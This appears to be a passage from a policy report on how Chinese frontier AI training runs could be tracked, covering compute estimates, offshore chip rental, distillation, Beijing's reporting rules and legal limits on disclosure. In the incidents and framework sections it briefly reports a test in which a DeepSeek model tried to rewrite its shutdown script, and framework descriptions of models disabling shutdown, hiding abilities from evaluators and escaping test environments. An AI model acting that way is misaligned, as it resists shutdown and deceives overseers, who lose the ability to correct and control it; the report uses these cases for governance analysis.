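Chip counts are therefore a poor guide to where the biggest runs happen. If developers send their heaviest training abroad and use older or Chinese chips at home for everything else, rented data centers abroad may have hosted much more than 36% of Chinese frontier training. Tom's Hardware names ByteDance and Alibaba as the most visible companies to do this. ChinaTalk doubted that chips rented abroad could be used for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delay. A reader objected that the delay hardly matters. This seems right, because the chips in a run have to exchange data quickly with one another, and they can all be in the same building in Johor. The reader thought Chinese limits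 on exporting user data were the bigger obstacle.

The location of Chinese training is probably changing now. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to rent chip capacity abroad a week before the remote-access rule took effect. Moonshot asked about data centers in Europe, mainly for running models but also for training them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported that by December 1, Nvidia had told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments. Washington has some leverage over the operators of these foreign data centers, but it would have none over the operators of any training that moves to China.

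### Which Chinese models pass the thresholds?

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, made Chinese AI famous abroad and would not have triggered a report under either of the common thresholds. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. The formula of six operations per parameter per token counts only the active ones. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

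6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the European Union's threshold and a thirtieth of the 10^26 in California's law. Other large Chinese models, some of them older than DeepSeek-V3, took more compute:

| Model | Developer | Estimated FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 4.2 × 10^24 | Epoch AI, "likely" |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 9.4 × 10^24 or a little more | Published parameters and tokens |
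| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 1.0 × 10^25 | Cunningham, from published figures |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 1.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, high precision |
| GLM-4 | Z.ai | 1.2 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, high precision |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 1.5 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, "speculative" |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.4 × 10^25 | Cunningham, with an assumed number of tokens |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | 2.5 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, high precision |
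| GLM-4-Plus | Z.ai | 3.6 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, low precision |

DeepSeek V4-Pro could be on either side of the European threshold, because only DeepSeek knows exactly how many tokens it was trained on. *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, from The Decoder, gives the model 49 billion active parameters, and SemiAnalysis lists its training data as more than 32 trillion tokens. At exactly 32 trillion, the formula gives 9.4 × 10^24, and at about 34 trillion the run reaches the threshold of 10^25.

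The lower threshold therefore covers at least one model from most of the big Chinese developers, some by a narrow margin. But Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 probably falls well short of the higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP. The paper *Kimi K3* gives the model's active parameters as 104 billion but not the amount of training data, so Cunningham assumed 35 trillion tokens, the figure for LongCat. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would have taken about 160 trillion, so the model would fall short even if it was trained on four times as much data as Cunningham assumed. xAI's Grok 4 took about twenty times as much compute as Kimi K3 probably did.

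Export controls and the mixture-of-experts design help explain these low totals. If LongCat had used all 1.6 trillion of its parameters for every token, the same training data would have required 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about 33 times as much. Chinese developers short of good chips have a strong reason to save compute this way. Some Western commentators place Kimi K3 among frontier models, though its training run was about a quarter of the size of the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order.

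These estimates also cover only the final training run, which Cunningham puts at perhaps a fifth or less of the whole program. Before that run, a developer spends months training smaller models, comparing designs and testing data. An authority that collects reports only on final runs would not know about these experiments.

### Distillation

A developer can also save compute through distillation, which means sending a large number of questions to someone else's stronger model, collecting the answers, and training its own model to produce similar ones. This training takes very little compute. For example, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on ten billion tokens of answers would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP by the formula, less than a thousandth of the European threshold. The stronger model generates the answers on its owner's servers, where the activity looks like ordinary customer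 use.

The developer still needs a reasonably good model to start from. It can pre-train one itself, which may be a reportable run, or download an open model, in which case there may be no large run to report. A capable model can then appear in a country whose authority received no report, even though every company obeyed the rules.

On July 22, 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's best model on a large scale and of using Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to train its own model. Wallstreetcn reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied the next day, crediting China's progress to technological self-reliance and openness to cooperation, and objecting to turning trade and technology into political weapons. He did not address either accusation. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how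 the Bureau of Industry and Security then began to map the legal renting of chips abroad.

On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

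If distillation explains most of China's progress, the size of a Chinese training run is a poor guide to what the model can do, and the American companies whose models are being distilled have better evidence than any cloud provider. But the estimates for Kimi K3 and LongCat give some support to the view that large training runs still matter. Both developers seem to have carried out pre-training runs of about 10^25 FLOP or more, which they are unlikely to have paid for if distillation were enough. For now, distillation makes a compute threshold less reliable but still useful.

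### What can outsiders find out?

Chinese developers publish a lot about their models. Anyone who downloads an open model can count its parameters, and technical reports often give the amount of training data. The formula uses only these two numbers. Small details, such as Meituan's remark about memory, also help. But disclosure is voluntary and patchy. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights but not the number of tokens it was trained on. Alibaba sells access to Qwen3-Max without publishing its weights, which is partly why Epoch AI calls its estimate for that model speculative.

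When training compute figures are missing, Epoch AI estimates them from test scores, but its checks on models with known compute found that these estimates can be well off. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which actually used 7.9 × 10^24, so the method would have wrongly placed the model above the European threshold. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was too high by a factor of 4.6. In its notes on Chinese compute trends, Epoch AI also says its database may cover Chinese models less well because its staff find it harder to search Chinese-language documents, though it thinks few frontier models are missing.

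Estimates of the total number of chips are rougher. ChinaTalk published two, one based on supply and the other on what China's models would need, whose authors worked separately until the end. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which is encouraging, but the supply estimate has a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A reader pointed ChinaTalk to an official Chinese speech that gave the country's AI compute as 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop, or 10^15 operations a second, with 16-bit numbers. If the speech used that measure, its figure equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for the chips inside China.

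Smuggling accounts for much of the uncertainty. ChinaTalk estimates that about 452,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China (range 193,500 to 1,345,000), and Epoch AI estimates 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). ChinaTalk raised its central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of a single news story about a plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro. Customs records offer a partial check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

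Satellite images are better at finding large sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia building by building. Researchers judged that the first building was operating in June 2025 because the moving fans on its cooling towers left colored streaks in the image. They dated another building's opening to May 2026, partly from the cars parked outside. They estimated 170 megawatts for the computers by August, based on the cooling equipment, and 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on company statements and the likely types of chip. Each step adds an assumption. For a building still under construction, for example, they multiplied the reported capacity by the share of racks in use across the district, about 76%.

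Suppose Huawei gave the whole site to one job for 90 days at 30% of peak speed:

81,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP

The site may therefore be able to support a run above the higher threshold if its buildings can work together as one cluster. Images of the roof are not enough to determine how Huawei uses the chips. Neither is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which tracks who owns chips but not who uses them.

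Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the figures for known Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound, and they left China out of their chart of planned clusters because there was too little information. Offshore training is just as hard to track by satellite, since an image of Johor does not show which tenant is Chinese.

Timing is the greater difficulty for a tracking system. Most public estimates of Chinese training runs are based on released models, so they come weeks or months after the runs end. If a Chinese company trained a model and didn't release it, foreign researchers might see the data center and its cooling towers but never learn about the run.

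## What does Beijing already require its AI developers and cloud companies to report?

The Chinese government can learn far more about training in China than foreign researchers can from satellite images. But most of its reporting rules take effect when a company offers a finished service to the public, which may be months after the training run ended. Beijing wrote these rules mainly to control online content, fraud and hacking. No published national rule appears to require developers to report the start of a run or its total FLOP.

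### Who is renting the chips?

China already has a simple know-your-customer rule for cloud companies. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to check the real identity of anyone who signs up for internet access, a domain name, or a publishing or messaging service. The Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, in force since December 2022, explicitly extends this requirement to cloud services and server hosting. A company such as Alibaba Cloud must obtain a customer's identity when it agrees to provide the service, and refuse anyone who won't give it. The company keeps the records, but the police can demand them for an investigation. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises cloud companies.

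This is less than Egan and Heim wanted from American cloud companies, which they would also have had look for a customer's owners and keep a running total of the FLOP it used. A shell company with a valid business license can pass a real-name check. The state can find the owners another way, because since November 2024 most Chinese companies have had to register them with the market regulator, including anyone who holds 25% or more. But no rule requires anyone to combine these ownership records with the cloud companies' billing records to look for large training runs.

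### Filing a finished service

The main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online content. Since March 2022, its rules on recommendation algorithms have required companies to file an algorithm within ten working days of launching a service that could influence or mobilize public opinion. Companies submit their name, the type of algorithm, its use, and a self-assessment. In January 2023, rules on synthetic media extended this duty to software that generates text, images or video.

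The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, added a safety assessment. In practice, a company applies to its provincial CAC office, which passes the application to Beijing. The company then waits for approval before opening the service to the public. It submits its own safety assessment, its rules for labeling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A 2024 technical document for these assessments calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, with acceptable answers to at least 90% of those sampled. Most of the risks concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination or false information.

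Chinese law firms that prepare these applications also describe fields for the model's architecture, the size and sources of its training data, and the computing resources used to train it. The computing resources field is the closest thing to a compute record in the Chinese system, but it may be imprecise. A company could answer by naming its chips or cloud provider, and the law firms' descriptions don't mention a FLOP total or a start date. But if officials know the number of active parameters and training tokens, they can estimate the FLOP themselves. The measures also require companies to explain the source, scale and type of their training data to inspectors.

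The CAC had approved 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, when only a handful of Chinese models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so frontier models are a tiny part of its list. Models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad are exempt from approval. The requirement applies wherever a model was trained, so a developer that trains a model in Malaysia still needs approval to launch it in China. However, a Malaysian cloud company has no duty to tell the CAC who rented its chips.

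A newer procedure, which also registers finished products, covers models that leave the country. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by October 22 to release models openly and license them for use overseas. Days earlier, Beijing had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

### Ethics review before research begins

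One Chinese rule could, in principle, alert the government before training starts. The *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review*, which the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies put into force in December 2023, require an ethics committee to approve sensitive research in advance. Research on a special list, which includes developing models that can mobilize public opinion, also needs review by outside experts. Once the committee approves such a project, the organization has 30 days to register its plan on a national platform.

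The register lists research projects rather than individual training runs. One project could include dozens of runs, and registrants do not have to report chip numbers or FLOP. The outside review can also be skipped when another regulator's approval process already considers ethics. There is little public evidence of how consistently AI companies register their projects. Still, if a Chinese official wanted advance notice of frontier training, adding a few fields to the registration form might be easier than creating a new system.

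### Incidents

China's deadlines for reporting incidents are much shorter than those in California or New York. Under CAC rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a cybersecurity incident rated "relatively major" or worse, and most other companies have four. A leak of personal data about more than a million people meets that threshold. Companies must first report what happened, the damage and their response, then send a fuller report within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

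The theft of a model's weights or an AI agent breaking into another company's systems could qualify as a reportable incident if the harm were large enough. A worrying test result probably would not. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes an evaluation by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organization, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's safety filters and 12% with them. Safety researchers would want to know about this result, but the test involved no network failure or data leak.

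An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on January 1, 2026 added Article 20, which covers AI. Under it, the state supports AI research, promotes training data and computing power as infrastructure, and strengthens ethical rules and risk monitoring. Article 20 does not create a reporting duty, though it could support a later regulation on training runs. Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* explains that the amendments raised penalties without changing what network operators have to do.

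### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The government's most detailed account of AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not a law. A national standards committee, TC260, issues it under the CAC's guidance and has updated it every September since 2024. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) reports that the first version proposed requiring official assessment and approval for systems used in certain industries or above a level of computing and reasoning capacity that was still to be set. The proposal applied to market entry, so the assessment could have come after training.

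The 2025 version of TC260's AI safety framework added principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists the application, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use as factors in the grade, but not compute.

The latest version of the framework shows that Chinese officials share many of the concerns behind Western proposals for tracking. It describes models that have disabled shutdown scripts, hidden their abilities from evaluators, and broken out of test environments into real systems. The preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development, possibly beyond human control. The framework also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

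In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again"), law professor Wen Yuheng told the state broadcaster that the framework is guidance but that regulators can use it as a yardstick. Companies therefore have some reason to follow it. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("The main concerns of Framework 3.0"), Li Yangchun, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, an official from a CAC technical center acknowledged a continuing lack of regular expert testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and weak safeguards.

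### Does any agency count the compute?

Chinese agencies know a lot about data centers. Commercial operators need a telecom license, and large construction projects must pass an energy review. The 2023 version of the energy rules exempted only projects that used less than five million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year and little other energy. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, would use roughly 120 million kilowatt-hours a year. A provincial energy office should therefore know about a new data center that is too small for satellite analysts to notice.

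A Chinese official gave a national total for AI compute as of the end of 2025, which suggests that some agency also adds up capacity. Under a 2025 plan, the industry ministry is building a system of standard identifiers for public computing resources so that customers can find spare capacity anywhere in the country. To enforce the ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centers, officials have to find out which chips those sites contain. This information covers capacity and hardware but doesn't show who is using the chips or for what.

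Such a register also seems to be absent from the other two likely places, a national standard and a proposed AI law. Digital Policy Alert's *China* lists the standard, which covers AI computing platforms and took effect in February 2026, but the "T" in its number, GB/T 45958-2025, marks it as a recommendation. A group of Chinese legal scholars proposed the law in 2024. It would have put extra duties on general-purpose models above some level of compute, parameters or use, but the draft has no official status.

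That could change. A foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of reports by Bloomberg and others, says officials are planning legislation on data, computing power and algorithms. It gives no timetable, and legislation on computing power could just as easily involve subsidizing it as registering it.

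### Company promises

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments organized by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models and be more open about risks. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had already signed the international commitments announced at the Seoul AI summit that May. Companies that signed those agreed to give trusted parties, including their home governments, safety information that is too sensitive to publish. Neither set of commitments requires companies to notify anyone of a training run.

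DeepSeek's policy of December 3, 2026 is more specific. Liu explains it in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) ("DeepSeek publishes AI risk policy, with stricter review before its strongest models go open"). The company assesses each model for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, it compares the model with the best ones already available:

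- L1 models are less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can release them after the usual safety tests.
- L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. They need further risk analysis, and an internal ethics committee must approve the release of their weights.
- L3 models match or beat the leading closed models. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if the remaining risk is well below its limits, and the committee must approve this too.

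When DeepSeek tests models intended for open release, it leaves out the filters that protect its online service, because people who download the weights can run the models without them. The committee has at least seven members, the minimum set by the 2023 ethics rules. But here the company is reviewing its own models, after it has trained them. Liu notes that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

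### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in Paris in February 2025, is China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the fullest account of the association, describes it as a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies linked to the industry ministry. Its leading figures include the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao.

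Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and advised the government. It did not test models itself, although several of its members did, and it imposed no binding safety requirements on developers. Its exact relationship with the government was unclear. CnAISDA could help explain Chinese practice to foreign officials, but it could not order Alibaba to hand over a customer's records unless its role has grown considerably. The CAC and the industry ministry are better placed to collect such records.

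### What a tracking system could use

The table compares the information a tracking framework would need with what Chinese authorities already hold or can obtain.

| Information | What exists in China | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Business and ownership registers, cloud companies' identity records, CAC filings | A list of companies doing frontier training |
| Site | Telecom licenses, energy reviews | A link between a site and a training run |
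| Chips | Capacity totals, cloud companies' billing records | A known register of chips by developer |
| FLOP | Model and data details in CAC applications, which may allow an estimate | A required total and a common way to calculate it |
| Dates | Launch filings, some ethics registrations | The start and end of each run |
| Safety tests | Mainly content tests before launch | Required tests for dangerous capabilities |
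| Incidents | Cybersecurity reports within hours | Reports of dangerous behavior that causes no cybersecurity incident |

If a startup in Hangzhou began a 90-day training run on January 1 on chips rented from Alibaba, Alibaba would know that day who was using the chips and how many. The CAC might first see the model's details when the startup applied to launch a chatbot, weeks after the run ended around April 1. If the startup kept the model for its own engineers, it would not need to apply.

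## Why would Chinese companies and Beijing hold back information?

Under Chinese law, the government decides whether a company may send records of a training run to a foreign enforcement agency. Alibaba and the Hangzhou startup could tell a Chinese ministry about their 90-day run at any time, but they would take a serious legal risk by telling the US Commerce Department. They also have their own reasons to keep quiet, mainly that Washington could use the report to cut off their chip supply.

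### Laws on sending information abroad

The most direct prohibition is Article 36 of the Data Security Law, which forbids anyone in China to give data stored in the mainland to foreign "justice or law enforcement institutions" without official approval (DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). The law defines data as any record of information, so a one-page form with a FLOP total would count as data. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000). If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan and the company can lose its business licenses.

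The Bureau of Industry and Security, which investigates export violations, would almost certainly count as a law enforcement institution, but a foreign safety institute with no power to punish anyone might not. Records that exist only at a data center in Johor also seem to fall outside Article 36. The article also allows Chinese authorities to answer foreign requests under a treaty or on the basis of "equality and reciprocity".

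Separate rules cover "important data", which needs a government security assessment before it leaves China, whoever receives it. Nigel Cory, a trade consultant, warned a US congressional commission that this category is vague and that regulators can decide after the fact that commercial data was important (Cory 2026, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). Still, under rules from 2024, a company doesn't have to apply for an assessment unless a regulator has notified it that its data is important. Meituan published the number of chips it used for LongCat-2.0, and other developers could probably do the same today.

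China's state secrets law, as reproduced in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024), defines a state secret as a matter of national security or interest that an authority has classified through a legal procedure. An ordinary commercial training run is therefore not a state secret unless an official classifies it. But the law allows officials to classify information in wide categories. An older version, LexisNexis' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Protecting State Secrets*, includes economic development, science and technology.

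A national register might be more sensitive than any single entry in it. Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection* describes plans to monitor data that becomes a state secret when combined, and a list of every large cluster in China would be a good example. The 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", unclassified information from their work that could do harm if leaked. According to Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, this duty applies mainly to government staff. The official who compiled the register could therefore be less free to share it than the companies that supplied the figures.

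The newest obstacle is a set of regulations against foreign overreach that took effect on April 7, 2026. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* explains that the Justice Ministry can declare a foreign law or investigation improper and forbid everyone to comply with it. The ministry considers international law, how closely the matter is tied to the foreign country, and the harm to China or its companies. A Chinese company can ask for an exemption. Foreigners who help enforce a banned measure may have their assets in China frozen, and Chinese companies can sue them for losses.

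The ministry first used these powers against the European Union. The European Commission was investigating subsidies to Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and told Nuctech's European subsidiaries to hand over employees' emails stored on servers in China. Nuctech objected that this would break Chinese laws on data, personal information and state secrets. In August 2024, an EU court refused to suspend the demand, as A&O Shearman's *EU foreign subsidy regulation general court refuses to suspend* reports. On May 15, 2026, the Justice Ministry forbade anyone to help carry out the demand. Mei (2026), in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, points out that neither legal system excuses a company for obeying the other, so an exemption from Beijing may be the only way for Nuctech to avoid breaking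 either side's law.

The ministry issued a second order in August, over the EU's investigation of the online retailer JD.com. Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026) quotes the ministry's complaint that the EU had demanded extensive and unnecessary information located in China. An American demand for records of a training run in Hangzhou could well prompt a similar order. But both orders concerned foreign demands that Beijing had never agreed to, and the regulations forbid nothing until the ministry identifies a particular measure.

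France has had a comparable law since 1968. It forbids people to give foreign authorities economic, industrial or technical information that could harm French sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. China's laws are broader and its courts are less likely to restrain the government, but other governments also want to control foreign requests for information.

### The October 2026 export controls

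On October 16, 2026, Beijing proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies. They would join a catalog of sensitive technologies that companies either may not export or need a license to export, according to Hogan Lovells' *2024-2025 Global AI Trends Guide*. The Commerce Ministry called the revision routine and said it was not directed at any country, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade law, told the newspaper that the catalog would stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technology.

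The draft bans exports of the core technology of models trained on core national data, and of high-performing agents built for defense, critical infrastructure or central government work. The license requirement covers more models. It applies to the core technology of any model with at least 10^26 FLOP of computation, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models (荣, 2026, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, "No escape: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world").

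The first number is the threshold in California's law and in Biden's revoked order. Someone in the Chinese government evidently thinks a FLOP total is a workable measure. A developer would have to count its own FLOP to know whether it needs a license, and the ministry would need some way to check the count. Beijing could then get compute records that its domestic filing rules don't clearly require, but only from developers that want to export.

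荣 lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as models with more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but qualifies through its ranking. However, the draft exempts technology that is already public, including the open versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Baidu keeps ERNIE 5.0's weights private, so the exemption doesn't cover them.

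The controls apply when a company sells or licenses technology abroad, comes under foreign control, or installs an unpublished model on machines in another country. Reporting dates, chip counts and FLOP totals involves none of these, but the controls probably would apply to sending an unreleased model's weights or training code to a foreign evaluator. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that exporters have had to register some transfers since October 16, even though the rules are not yet final. Public comment closed on November 15.

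Beijing has already acted on its concern about losing technology. In 2025, the Chinese agent startup Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and Meta then agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese authorities ordered the parties to undo the deal. In July, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including ones the companies had not released. A register that recorded training runs as they began would reveal such models before their release.

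The table shows how each law would affect a training-run report.

| Law | Report sent directly to a foreign authority | Report shared by a Chinese authority |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Needs approval if the recipient is a justice or law enforcement body | Possible under a treaty or on a reciprocal basis |
| Important data rules | Needs a security assessment if a regulator has designated the data | Beijing could settle the question in advance |
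| State secrets law | Forbidden if the information is classified | Needs clearance, possibly even for unclassified figures |
| Regulations on foreign overreach | Forbidden once the Justice Ministry has issued an order against the demand | No obstacle if Beijing has agreed to share |
| Draft export controls | Chip and FLOP figures probably allowed; closed models' core technology needs a license | Probably the same |

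These laws would make it hard for Chinese companies to report to Washington, but they are a fairly weak obstacle to a scheme that Beijing has joined. They give the Chinese government plenty of grounds to refuse disclosure, but in most cases it could also approve it.

### What a truthful report would expose

A FLOP total alone reveals little about how a developer got its chips. The total for Moonshot's Kimi K3 could have come from Nvidia chips in Thailand or Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. If Moonshot also reported the site and the type of chip, US officials would know which supplier or data center to put under pressure. A developer that had used smuggled chips would give them evidence against its smuggler. Reports about Huawei chips would help Washington work out how many Huawei can make and which foreign parts it still needs.

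Such a report could also change what foreign suppliers are legally expected to know. An operator that had seen a customer's name in a register would find it hard to claim ignorance under the November 2026 rule.

Chinese companies have good reason to expect Washington to act on what it learns. Rhodium Group's *All In* describes how the Commerce Department rewrote its 2022 chip limits within a year because the first version had not worked as intended. In 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security studied the legal renting of chips abroad and introduced a license requirement a few months later. Disclosing ownership records carries a similar risk. Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* recounts how the Bureau extended its restrictions in September 2025 to any company at least 50% owned by companies on its lists. Washington suspended that rule in November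 2025, but the rule had shown that Washington could use shareholder records to decide which companies were allowed to buy American technology.

Companies that Washington identifies as a threat can also lose customers. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry protested sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets and an order that US civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI products, calling both discriminatory. In the same statement, the ministry still urged Washington to make good use of the two countries' new AI dialogue.

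Openness would hurt China more than the United States because China has less compute. A cluster of 50,000 H100s is about 1.8% of the compute available to Chinese companies, on ChinaTalk's central estimate, but only about 0.35% of the US total, based on Epoch AI's figures. Registering a cluster that size would therefore reveal about five times as large a share of China's compute, and losing it would do correspondingly more harm. The United States could also do more with the information because it controls sales of the best chips. Beijing could do much less with a list of American data centers, although it controls some of the minerals that chipmakers need.

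A weaker country can protect itself by keeping its rival uncertain about its strength. If China's true total is near the bottom of ChinaTalk's wide range, American officials would learn from a full report that their controls are working, and might be encouraged to close the remaining gaps. The Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1955, when President Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other photograph it from the air. Khrushchev dismissed the plan as espionage. Photographs would have shown that he had far fewer bombers than many Americans feared.

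But that secrecy had a drawback, since fear of Soviet bombers led the United States to build more of its own. An American official today can similarly use the top of ChinaTalk's range to argue for tighter controls. Silence also gives companies only limited protection. Moonshot filed no report about GB300 chips in Thailand, but the White House still accused it of using them.

Even so, exposure is the best-supported reason for Chinese companies to hold back information. It is strongest as a reason to withhold chip types, suppliers and sites, and much weaker for a total that outsiders may be able to calculate once a model is public.

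### Military computing and the H20 dispute

US officials defend chip controls on military grounds. When Washington tightened them in 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the aim was to limit access to chips that could power computers critical to Chinese military applications, according to IET's *US to enforce new restrictions on China chips*. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology, strengthens this case. It also gives Beijing a reason to hide the capacity of a commercial data center that does some defense work.

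The amount of military work run on Chinese commercial clouds is not public, so it is hard to say how many sites this concern affects. The US Defense Department buys computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and would not want the military workloads it runs there listed in an international register either.

Beijing is especially suspicious of monitoring technology made in the United States. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The CAC noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to include location tracking, and cited American experts as saying that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the CAC published no technical evidence of any.

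The summons may also have had a commercial motive. Only about two weeks earlier, Washington had agreed to let H20 sales resume, and Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy more Chinese chips. Cory notes that the CAC also never disclosed the factual basis for its 2023 security review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips. However, the tracking proposal was real. US senators had introduced a bill in May 2025 that would require advanced chips to have a way of confirming their location before export.

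The H20 dispute is therefore good evidence that Beijing would resist American monitoring inside Chinese data centers, either because it fears sabotage or because claiming to fear it is useful. The dispute is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to written reports, which don't require a developer to install anything.

### Can other governments trust a regulator under the Party?

The CAC belongs to the Communist Party as well as the state. Cory calls it a "single institution with two nameplates". It is listed under the Party's Central Committee, and Xi Jinping chairs the commission above it. Foreigners cannot reliably tell whether one of its decisions reflects regulation or Party instructions, and no independent court can overrule the agency. Cory also found no public record of direct dealings between the CAC and any US government agency.

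Party leaders could order the CAC to send a false report abroad. China has no independent regulator that might refuse, and no independent courts or newspapers to make the lie harder to maintain, so other governments would be right to give less weight to a Chinese figure they could not check. But the Soviet Union also had no independent regulators when it and the United States signed the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of nuclear missiles, and American inspectors still confirmed that it destroyed more than 1,800 of them. Computing is harder to inspect than missiles, but that would be true even if China had an independent regulator.

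A company could also deceive the central government with the help of local officials. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air monitors to improve the readings, and a court later sent several of them to prison. The CAC relies on local offices too, and a 2025 study that Cory cites found that some put growing the digital economy ahead of enforcement. An office in Hangzhou might be slow to question a successful local developer's figures. Party control could help, because an order from Beijing can override local interests.

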